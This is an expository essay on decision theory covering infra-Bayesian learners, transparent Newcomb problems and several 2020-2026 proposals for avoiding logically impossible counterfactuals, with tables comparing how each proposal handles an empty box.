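$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\left|\min_{\pi}E_{M}^{\pi}[L^{\gamma}]-\min_{\pi}E_{\nu}^{\pi}[L^{\gamma}]\right|=0.$$

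The lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the actual problem as the agent becomes more patient. Policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the actual problem.

The first half of the proof is that the agent's worst case is never better than the truth, because the correct forecast is always among those it considers. For the second half, suppose the agent follows π\* in every round. By pseudocausality, any forecast that leaves it worse off than it should be also has some chance of leading to a contradiction. Let *a* be the largest share of the probability that can survive a round with such a forecast. After *m* of these rounds, at most *a*^*m* is left, and the total loss can't exceed that. If *a* is 0.9, 50 such rounds leave at most about 0.5% of the probability. The worst case can therefore contain only a limited number of harmful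 false forecasts, and these matter less as the rounds go on.

Repetition helps because a contradiction removes the whole history in which it occurs. If the agent falsifies a forecast in round 50, its losses in the first 49 rounds disappear too.

### A small chance of a full box

The method fails because the agent may never see a full box, so Gelb turns to the noisy predictor, which fills the box with probability ε even after forecasting two-boxing. Its forecasts are still perfect in the actual problem, and only the filling of the box is unreliable.

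An agent wrongly forecast to take both now has a chance of ε in each round to see a full box and take only that one. Suppose ε is 1%, and compare two agents who both take both boxes when the large one is empty. Their worst-case losses per round are:

| Rounds | Takes both on seeing a full box | Takes one on seeing a full box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.366 |
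| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 | 0.004 |

In a single round the two are tied. If the false forecast is repeated for *n* rounds, only (1 − ε)^*n* of the probability remains for the agent who takes one box. In a long series, the worst case for this agent is false forecasts in about 100 rounds and correct ones in the rest. Its loss eventually falls to 0.001, the cost of winning $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000. With infinite Nirvana, one round would be enough, because any chance of falsifying the forecast makes that environment infinitely good.

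In this model, a disposition to force a contradiction helps only if the false forecast would give the agent some chance to act on that disposition. The empty-box version meets this requirement even with a perfect predictor, because if the predictor wrongly forecast that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box, it would leave the box empty. Soares requires only that the predictor consider what the agent would do in a situation, even if no forecast would bring that situation about.

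Predictor errors also have a different role here. In the 2017 argument, they are a problem because they let the bad situation happen to somebody. In the full-box version, Gelb's agent needs the predictor to err sometimes, because otherwise nothing protects the agent from a false forecast about a box it never sees.

### Does the agent only get out what someone put in?

One critic on LessWrong called the Nirvana trick a "philosophical shell game" because the modeller gives infinite value to the cases he wants to exclude, so that the worst-case rule ignores them, when he could have crossed them out by hand. The critic thought the failure in transparent Newcomb confirmed this by showing that the trick doesn't explain counterfactuals and only restates the modeller's assumptions.

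The critic is right about a single round of Newcomb's problem. Crossing out the two contradictory cells of the table gives the same answer more simply, and so does EDT if the agent is certain that the predictor never errs. But the failure in the full-box version seems to count against the rest of the criticism. If modellers could cross out whatever they liked, they would have crossed out the false forecast there too. The rule for removing branches is fixed in advance, and it can give an answer that its inventors didn't want.

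Kosoy replied that Nirvana is unnecessary, since a model can let the probability vanish, as Gelb's later model does. She thought the critic had missed a more important point, that CDT and EDT assume the agent already knows how the world works, whereas a real agent has to learn it. An ordinary reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions work, may never find the best policy in a repeated problem with a predictor, although it learns to take one box in Newcomb's original problem. An infra-Bayesian learner provably finds the best policy if the problem satisfies pseudocausality.

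This is a real advantage, but Kosoy acknowledged that the guarantee describes what a good learner would achieve and doesn't supply an efficient program. A learner can try whole policies blindly until it finds a good one, but she considered that beside the point because the aim is to exploit regularities in the world. She pointed to algorithms with good guarantees for simpler classes of problem, and expected one to exist for the models that problems such as counterfactual mugging require.

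Kosoy was inclined to think that nobody should expect an agent to succeed in the full-box version. If an agent observes something that one of its hypotheses rules out, it has to drop that hypothesis and act on the others to learn anything. UDT would have it keep following the best policy under the refuted hypothesis, which she called being "too updateless". She proposed making pseudocausality part of the test for whether a decision problem is fair. Everyone needs some such test, since one can always invent a problem that rewards a silly trait, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

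The critic thought learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that one could prove this impossible but did not offer a proof.

Her argument about learning is strong for an agent that sees an empty box and knows that it will take only that box, because its beliefs have been refuted. It is less clear why the argument should excuse the failure in the full-box version. If an agent would take only one box on seeing it full, and the predictor forecasts this correctly, the agent sees a full box and takes it, so it observes nothing impossible. Gelb's model goes wrong because it includes a false forecast that the actual predictor would never make.

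Kosoy soon corrected herself on this case, after her husband Marcus pointed out that she had misdescribed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory she had published in November 2021. The theory describes the world from outside, as a physical system in which the agent's program may be running. Pseudocausality is not quite the right test of fairness for it. In a natural version of the repeated full-box problem, an infra-Bayesian physicalist agent would take one box.

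A physicalist agent can still depart from UDT, and Kosoy gave two examples. In one, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. A UDT agent takes one box. A physicalist agent may take both. This is because it sees a version of itself that pressed a button it never meant to press as "not really me", and therefore unpredictable.

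In the other example, the agent sees a light, presses button A or B, and plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. But the light is always red. A UDT agent would take one box if it saw the impossible green light, and it takes both after red, so it finds the box full and gets the extra $1,000. A physicalist agent may take both boxes whichever colour it sees. If it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong, and it would have no reason to keep acting for the benefit of an agent that sees red.

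## Attempts to do without logically impossible worlds, 2020 to 2026

An infra-Bayesian agent never has to describe a contradictory world, because it only needs to know how much probability the contradiction removes. By contrast, an FDT agent that knows its own code has to suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't return, and then work out what else would be different. Critics doubt that this question has a right answer, and since 2020 several proposals have tried to give agents something else to suppose.

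### Would the other function change too?

Bentham's Bulldog made this objection in 2026 using Newcomb's problem. Suppose your decision function returns "one box", and the predictor forecast this by running a function similar but not identical to yours. To evaluate taking both boxes under FDT, you have to imagine the impossible world where your function returns "both". Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about whether the predictor's function would also return "both" in that world. Since evaluating any act under FDT depends on a question like this, he concludes that FDT gives almost no recommendations.

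He makes an exception for a predictor that runs an exact simulation. This exception covers the clearest cases of strict contradiction, because when a predictor calls the agent's own function, there is no second function whose output could be in doubt. The charge is therefore stronger for the imperfect predictors that people might meet. Neal's present-day predictor, for example, might work from a participant's age, course grades and place of birth.

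An obvious repair is to ask how *likely* the predictor's function is to return "both", given that yours does. Bentham's Bulldog objects with a case in which a gene makes people much more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor merely tests for the gene. Learning that your function returns "one box" would be evidence that you lack the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box. This is EDT's reasoning applied before any observation, and FDT is supposed to reject it. Counting only correlations with other algorithms does not help either. In the smoking problem, an algorithm could test people for the lesion and damage the health of those who have it. Refusing to smoke would then be evidence that the algorithm will not harm you.

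FDT also needs a criterion for when two physical processes run the same algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog repeats MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same in both countries, but they compute the same thing in different notation if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and the rest is interpretation.

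One reader replied that the calculators match if learning the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. This test is useless to someone who already knows both outputs, but an agent that is still deciding doesn't yet know its own. The test works well for the calculators but less well for a predictor that has only a rough model of the agent, because learning the agent's output then gives you some evidence about the forecast, just as it gives you some evidence about the gene.

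### When the probabilities stop adding up

Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that counterlogical suppositions break the laws of probability. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could adapt a theorem of James Joyce's to FDT. Joyce's *representation theorem* shows that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences and beliefs meet some simple constraints. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs still obey the laws of probability after the agent supposes an act. If a counterlogical supposition breaks those laws, FDT loses the theorem's support.

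Schwarz also points out that we understand suppositions best when they concern a particular event at a particular time. The supposition that FDT returns *A* for this problem concerns every agent who has ever followed FDT, and he knows of no good model for supposing something so general, even when it could be true.

A replacement for counterlogicals can work in some problems but not others. In the original Newcomb problem, the agent hasn't seen inside the large box, so a world where it takes one box and finds $1,000,000 is consistent with everything it has observed. In the empty-box version of transparent Newcomb, the agent sees that the large box is empty, so a world where that box holds $1,000,000 is inconsistent with what it sees. A theory can therefore avoid supposing any mathematical falsehood and recommend taking one box in the original problem, but still recommend taking both when the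 agent sees an empty box.

### Using only plain conditionals

A 2020 critique of counterlogicals offers two replacements. The first, *counterfactual nonrealism*, holds that there are facts about the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes, but none about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While deciding, the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can look for true statements of the form "if I take this action, I get at least this much", where "if" has the same meaning as in the five-and-ten problem. It then chooses the action with the best guarantee.

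In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has the predictor's code can prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and "if I take both, I get $1,000", so it takes one box. These statements stop being useful once the agent has acted, or has thought long enough to know what it will do. Any "if" statement about the other action is then true simply because its "if" part is false.

The critique accepts that this leads to a kind of relativism. An action may be open from the point of view of the agent deciding and closed from the point of view of somebody with a faster computer. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well, because the second agent's alternatives may be trivial for the first. The method also allows spurious proofs, so it probably needs the chicken rule. The critique concedes that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

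The agent also adds its observations to its beliefs, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it has seen heads. Before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to paying.

The effect is odder when a perfect predictor shows the agent an open box. In the empty-box version, an agent who sees an empty box can prove that it won't take only that box. The chicken rule then makes it take only that box, as Soares recommends. But in the full-box version, an agent who sees $1,000,000 can prove that it won't take both boxes, so the chicken rule makes it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The agent forces contradictions whether or not it gains by doing so, so it wins in the first version only by luck.

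### A different choice means different code

The second replacement keeps counterfactuals but changes what they are about. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that A returns X. It then tries to work out what would have happened if it had taken action Y after learning that its code was A. This seems to require a world where A returns Y, which is mathematically impossible.

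According to the 2020 critique, the robot has made a mistake. If it had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been, say, B instead of A, and it would never have learned that its code was A. Under this view, called *policy-dependent source code*, even what an agent reads about itself depends on its whole policy. The alternative world contains no contradiction, because in that world the programmers wrote B.

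This view keeps the harder verdict, that the agent should take only the box even when it sees that the box is empty. If the agent had that policy, its code would have been different, the predictor would have examined that code, and the box would have been full. The agent sets aside its observation of the empty box for the same reason that it sets aside its observation of code A. In the critique's proposal, the agent is meant to be updateless about observations while still using whatever mathematics it has proved.

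The chicken rule is also unnecessary. A spurious proof starts from the fact that code A returns X, but an agent considering Y assumes that its code isn't A, so the proof implies nothing about what would happen if the agent chose Y.

The drawback is that the programmers must have had some reason to write B, so the past must differ too, back to a different random event, different initial conditions or different laws of nature. One critic pointed out that the most plausible world with different code might be very unlike ours, and that how rich or dangerous that world is has little to do with the decision.

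The critic gave an example based on a repeated five-and-ten problem, in which going left has always paid 10. To consider going right, the agent must imagine a version of itself that has had the same experience and goes right anyway. One of many such versions goes right if it has played at least ten rounds and gone right in at most a tenth of them. Suppose the worlds that produce these versions vary widely, and about one in ten is much richer than ours. The agent will then soon find a version from a very rich world and copy it, in the hope of being that version. It might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. The critic admitted that this was a loose argument about a theory that nobody had yet worked out.

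The defence was that counterlogicals require something stranger, because if an agent's code is designed to choose the best action, it is harder to imagine that code choosing the worse one than to imagine the agent having different code. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the critic, who was worried about what the agent would expect to gain in the more natural world, where its code is different.

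Another participant suggested changing the code as little as possible. The alternative code, A′, is the same as A except that it returns Y in this one situation. This keeps the rest of the world close to ours, though somebody must still have typed in the exception. Such an exception may also be the sort of dumb reason for crossing that the troll at the bridge punishes.

### Whichever algorithm I have

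Kocurek makes the supposition possible more simply, by reading "my decision algorithm" as whichever algorithm I happen to have. He argues that this reading is probably enough to get the results FDT's defenders want, namely that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, smokes in the smoking problem, and stays home in the Death in Damascus problem.

He also states exactly when the escape fails. Let δ be the function the agent actually runs, and let δ̂ stand for whichever function she runs in a given world. The double bar means "on the supposition that". The two readings come to the same thing for an agent who satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness:

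$$P(\hat\delta=\delta \,\|\, \hat\delta\text{ returns }a)=P(\hat\delta=\delta \,\|\, \delta\text{ returns }a)=1$$

An agent who meets this condition is certain that she would still be running δ, whatever output she supposes it to have. Few people are in that position. Kocurek imagines someone who learns her own algorithm from years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that he is sure he would follow it whatever it recommended. Artificial agents are more likely to meet the condition, and FDT was developed with them in mind.

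Even for everyone else, the easier reading assumes that the different algorithm was in place before the forecast. If my algorithm had changed only after the predictor examined me, the forecast would be the same and the box would still be empty. Kocurek describes the algorithm's output as a common cause of the decision and the prediction, which requires the same assumption. Anyone who accepts it for Newcomb's problem has accepted most of what the empty-box version requires, which is that the box in front of me would have been full if I had always had an algorithm that takes only the empty box.

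### When the agent does know its code

For agents that do satisfy the condition, Kocurek treats a counterlogical as a shift in the meaning of words. Since there is no world where the function δ returns something else, we reinterpret the symbol "δ" so that the sentence "δ returns both" is true at some world, and then ask what else is true there. He thinks this helps explain how people could know which counterlogicals are true, because they already know how to reason about other ways of using words.

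It also lets him answer the worry about probability. An agent that supposes both A and not-A gives each probability 1, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent may use "not" in an unusual way, different from how the theorist uses it to state the laws of probability. When the agent gives probability 1 to both A and its own "not A", the theorist can still say that the probability that A is not true is 0, so the sum is correct under the theorist's use of "not".

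We already need this distinction to describe some real people. Intuitionist logicians don't accept "A or not A" for every A, so an intuitionist may give some sentences of that form a probability below 1. We can still describe her beliefs with ordinary probabilities if we use our own "not" when we state the laws of probability.

This seems a good answer to the formal objection. A supposition can be impossible without making the agent's probabilities incoherent. But the laws of probability don't determine whether the box contains $1,000,000 under that supposition.

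*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a short and openly speculative piece, shows how much remains unsettled by listing several ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might work normally except for this one pair of numbers. The plus sign might stand for subtraction. "1048" might name some other number, or people might write everything to the right of an equals sign in base 16. Likewise, if FDT "returned" two-boxing, it might have an exception for this one problem, or "FDT" might name a different theory.

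When a predictor calls the agent's own function, it is natural to change the meaning of the function's name everywhere at once, so that the forecast changes with the choice. But if the predictor runs a rough model under another name, we have no basis for deciding whether to change the meaning of that name too, so Bentham's Bulldog's question returns as a question about words. Kocurek grants that context has to determine which interpretations are reasonable, and that the problem in a sense remains.

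*Contaminated Worlds Theory* also suggests using the contradictions to choose between options. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two lets us prove anything, including 0 = 1, while supposing that it recommends one does not. An agent could therefore reject every option whose supposition proves everything and take the one that remains. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* acknowledges that no general procedure can detect every such option. A worse problem is that whatever a program does will pass this test, however foolish it is. If a program always takes both boxes, for example, then taking both is its only option free of contradiction.

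### Uncertainty about one's own policy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces counterlogicals with ordinary doubt. Its framework, MUPI, describes an agent whose hypotheses are whole *universes*. A universe here is a program that generates both the agent's actions and everything the agent observes. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and so doesn't know what its own policy is. To evaluate an action, it supposes that it takes that action and updates its beliefs accordingly:

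$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,Q_\lambda(h,a)$$

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, *a* is the action, *w* is the probability of universe λ given both, and *Q* with subscript λ is the value of the action in that universe. If the universes are deterministic, conditioning on *a* rules out all those where the agent does something else. The agent then takes the action for which the remaining universes have the highest expected value. It behaves as though it were choosing which universe to live in, although it only conditions on actions that, for all it knows, it might take.

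In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the copy cooperates in every universe where the agent does, so the agent cooperates. With the payoffs from the earlier games between copies, it would also cooperate with an imperfect copy that makes the same choice with probability above 75%. The same reasoning leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

MUPI is a form of EDT, and its agent takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem after seeing that one is empty. The history *h* includes what the agent has seen, so every universe it still considers contains an empty box. Taking only that box is worth nothing, and taking both is worth $1,000. A good predictor will therefore have left the box empty. The agent also pays in XOR blackmail, because once it has seen the letter, paying is evidence that its house has no termites.

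*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines two kinds of evidential agent. An *action-evidential* agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a *policy-evidential* agent also uses its plan for the rest of its life. MUPI adopts the action-evidential version because the policy-evidential one is hard to formalise in its setting, and because the action-evidential one is closer to how current AI models make predictions. Switching to the policy-evidential version would not solve the problem with an empty box, because that version uses only the plan from now on and agrees with the action-evidential one when the agent has one decision left. Neither version depends on what the agent would have done on seeing something else.

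Both frameworks also exclude strict contradictions from the start. Everitt and colleagues require the agent to give every action some probability, since it can't condition on an action with probability zero. MUPI requires every possible history to have a positive probability. Such an agent can't be certain that a predictor never errs. If it sees an empty box and considers taking only that box, it concludes that it may be in one of the rare universes where the predictor was wrong.

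An agent that knows its own code may be unable to keep such doubts. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard Bayesian theory assumes agents know all the consequences of what they know, so a Bayesian agent that knows its source code should know what it will do. MUPI's agents begin without that knowledge, but under the framework's assumptions their predictions of their own behaviour become accurate over time. The actions they don't take then occur only in universes they consider very unlikely.

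*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that this can trap an agent. If an agent believes that departing from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, it never departs from the policy and so never finds out that the belief is wrong. For any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, there are starting beliefs that make that policy look best. For example, an agent could take the $5 forever because it thinks only agents in terrible universes take the $10. Random exploration might free the agent, but it might also cause damage that the agent can't undo.

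### Matches that an agent can build and test

Pragmatic FDT, proposed in 2026, leaves the theory of counterlogicals alone and gives the agent a procedure. The agent looks for processes in the world that match its own way of deciding, where two processes match if they give the same outputs for the same inputs once we relabel them. The two calculators match, because adding or removing a minus sign turns the outputs of one into those of the other. In Newcomb's problem, the procedure goes as follows:

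1. **Find the default.** The agent works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth. If it expects the large box to be empty, this is taking both boxes, for $1,000.
2. **Search for matches.** It looks for processes that probably match its own, and finds the predictor's simulation.
3. **Evaluate them.** It asks which assignment of outputs to inputs would be best, assuming that its choice also sets the outputs of the simulation. If the match is genuine with probability *p*, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000.
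4. **Adopt the best match or keep the default.** Taking one box beats $1,000 if *p* is above 0.1%, so the agent takes one box.

Evidence that two processes match can take several forms. An exact copy hardly needs checking, but processes can also match without being copies. For example, two programs may sort a list by different methods and always return the same result. When the agent can't see inside a process, it can try many inputs and look for one where the outputs differ. It can also use randomised trials to test whether a supposed predictor's predictions depend on people's decisions or on something merely correlated with them.

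This gives a clear answer to Bentham's Bulldog's gene. No test would show the gene changing with the agent's decision, so there is no match, and the agent takes both boxes. It also takes both if the predictor relies on nationality, using the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. MacAskill had objected that, as a predictor becomes more sophisticated, FDT must at some point switch suddenly from two boxes to one. Pragmatic FDT does imply such a switch, at the point where the agent first finds a match it can use. It also predicts that an agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation will switch back, taking one box in the simulation and both in reality.

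A fixed program that follows these steps still supposes that its outputs are different from its actual outputs. If it reasoned far enough, it would reach a contradiction and could then prove anything. The proposal has the agent stop before that happens. The agent uses a fixed description of its inputs and outputs and a fixed standard for what counts as a match, and it doesn't ask how its code could have produced the new outputs. CDT does something similar when it sets an act directly and cuts it off from its causes.

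The proposal therefore still uses the impossible supposition, but within limits. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't explain what makes one answer correct, and a predictor can exploit those limits. By the proposal's own account, its agent fails if a predictor rewards it for choosing its second-best option. Finding matches can also be arbitrarily difficult. Two agents with different skill at finding them will choose differently in the same problem, and an agent that finds none falls back on CDT.

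Whether pragmatic FDT keeps the harder verdict depends on whether the agent in step 3 ranks complete assignments of outputs to inputs by what it expected before looking or by what it knows after seeing the empty box. The four steps don't specify which. If it uses its earlier expectations, the best assignment is to take only the large box on "empty" and both boxes on "full", which wins $1,001,000. If it ranks them after seeing the empty box, it must assume both that the simulation returned "one" and that the box is empty, which the predictor's rule forbids. The proposal's defence of taking Left in Bomb suggests the first interpretation. But the proposal also has the agent fall back on CDT when others try to extort something from it by predicting it, and a CDT program that finds the virus deployed pays the researcher.

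### Which proposals let the agent give up what it sees

All of these proposals except the test for contaminated options can recommend taking one box in the original problem, but they differ on the empty box.

| Proposal | What the agent supposes | Newcomb's problem | Sees an empty box in the empty-box version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditionals | An action, together with everything it has seen | One box | Takes only that box if it follows the chicken rule, whether or not this pays |
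| Policy-dependent source code | A policy, with code to match | One box | Takes only that box |
| Whichever algorithm I have | A different algorithm, already there before the forecast | One box | Takes only that box |
| Shifted meanings | Another meaning for the function's name | One box, if the meaning also shifts in the predictor's code | Takes only that box, on the same condition |
| MUPI | An action, in universes that fit its history | One box | Takes both |
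| Pragmatic FDT | New outputs for itself and its match | One box | Takes only that box, if it ranks outputs by its beliefs before looking |

Schwarz noticed that FDT can evaluate an act by situations in which the agent doesn't perform it, which explains the pattern. In his blackmail case, refusing to pay is good under FDT because an agent who would refuse probably never receives the demand, and so has nothing to refuse. The empty-box version is the extreme case, because the best policy includes taking only the large box if it is empty, but an agent with that policy always finds $1,000,000 in it and takes both boxes.

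A theory that scores an act by what happens in worlds where the agent performs it can't count that $1,000,000 in favour of taking the empty box, because nobody who wins the money takes an empty box. MUPI has this limit, however well it handles impossibility, because it conditions on the action. To get the harder verdict, a theory has to score the answer that the agent's procedure gives to the input "empty", including in worlds where only the predictor's simulation receives that input.

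The supposition this requires can be possible, as it is when "my algorithm" means whichever algorithm I have. A person can accept that the supposition makes sense and still deny that it should guide someone looking at an empty box. Kocurek defends FDT against the charge that its counterlogicals are hopeless, but he is a causal decision theorist.
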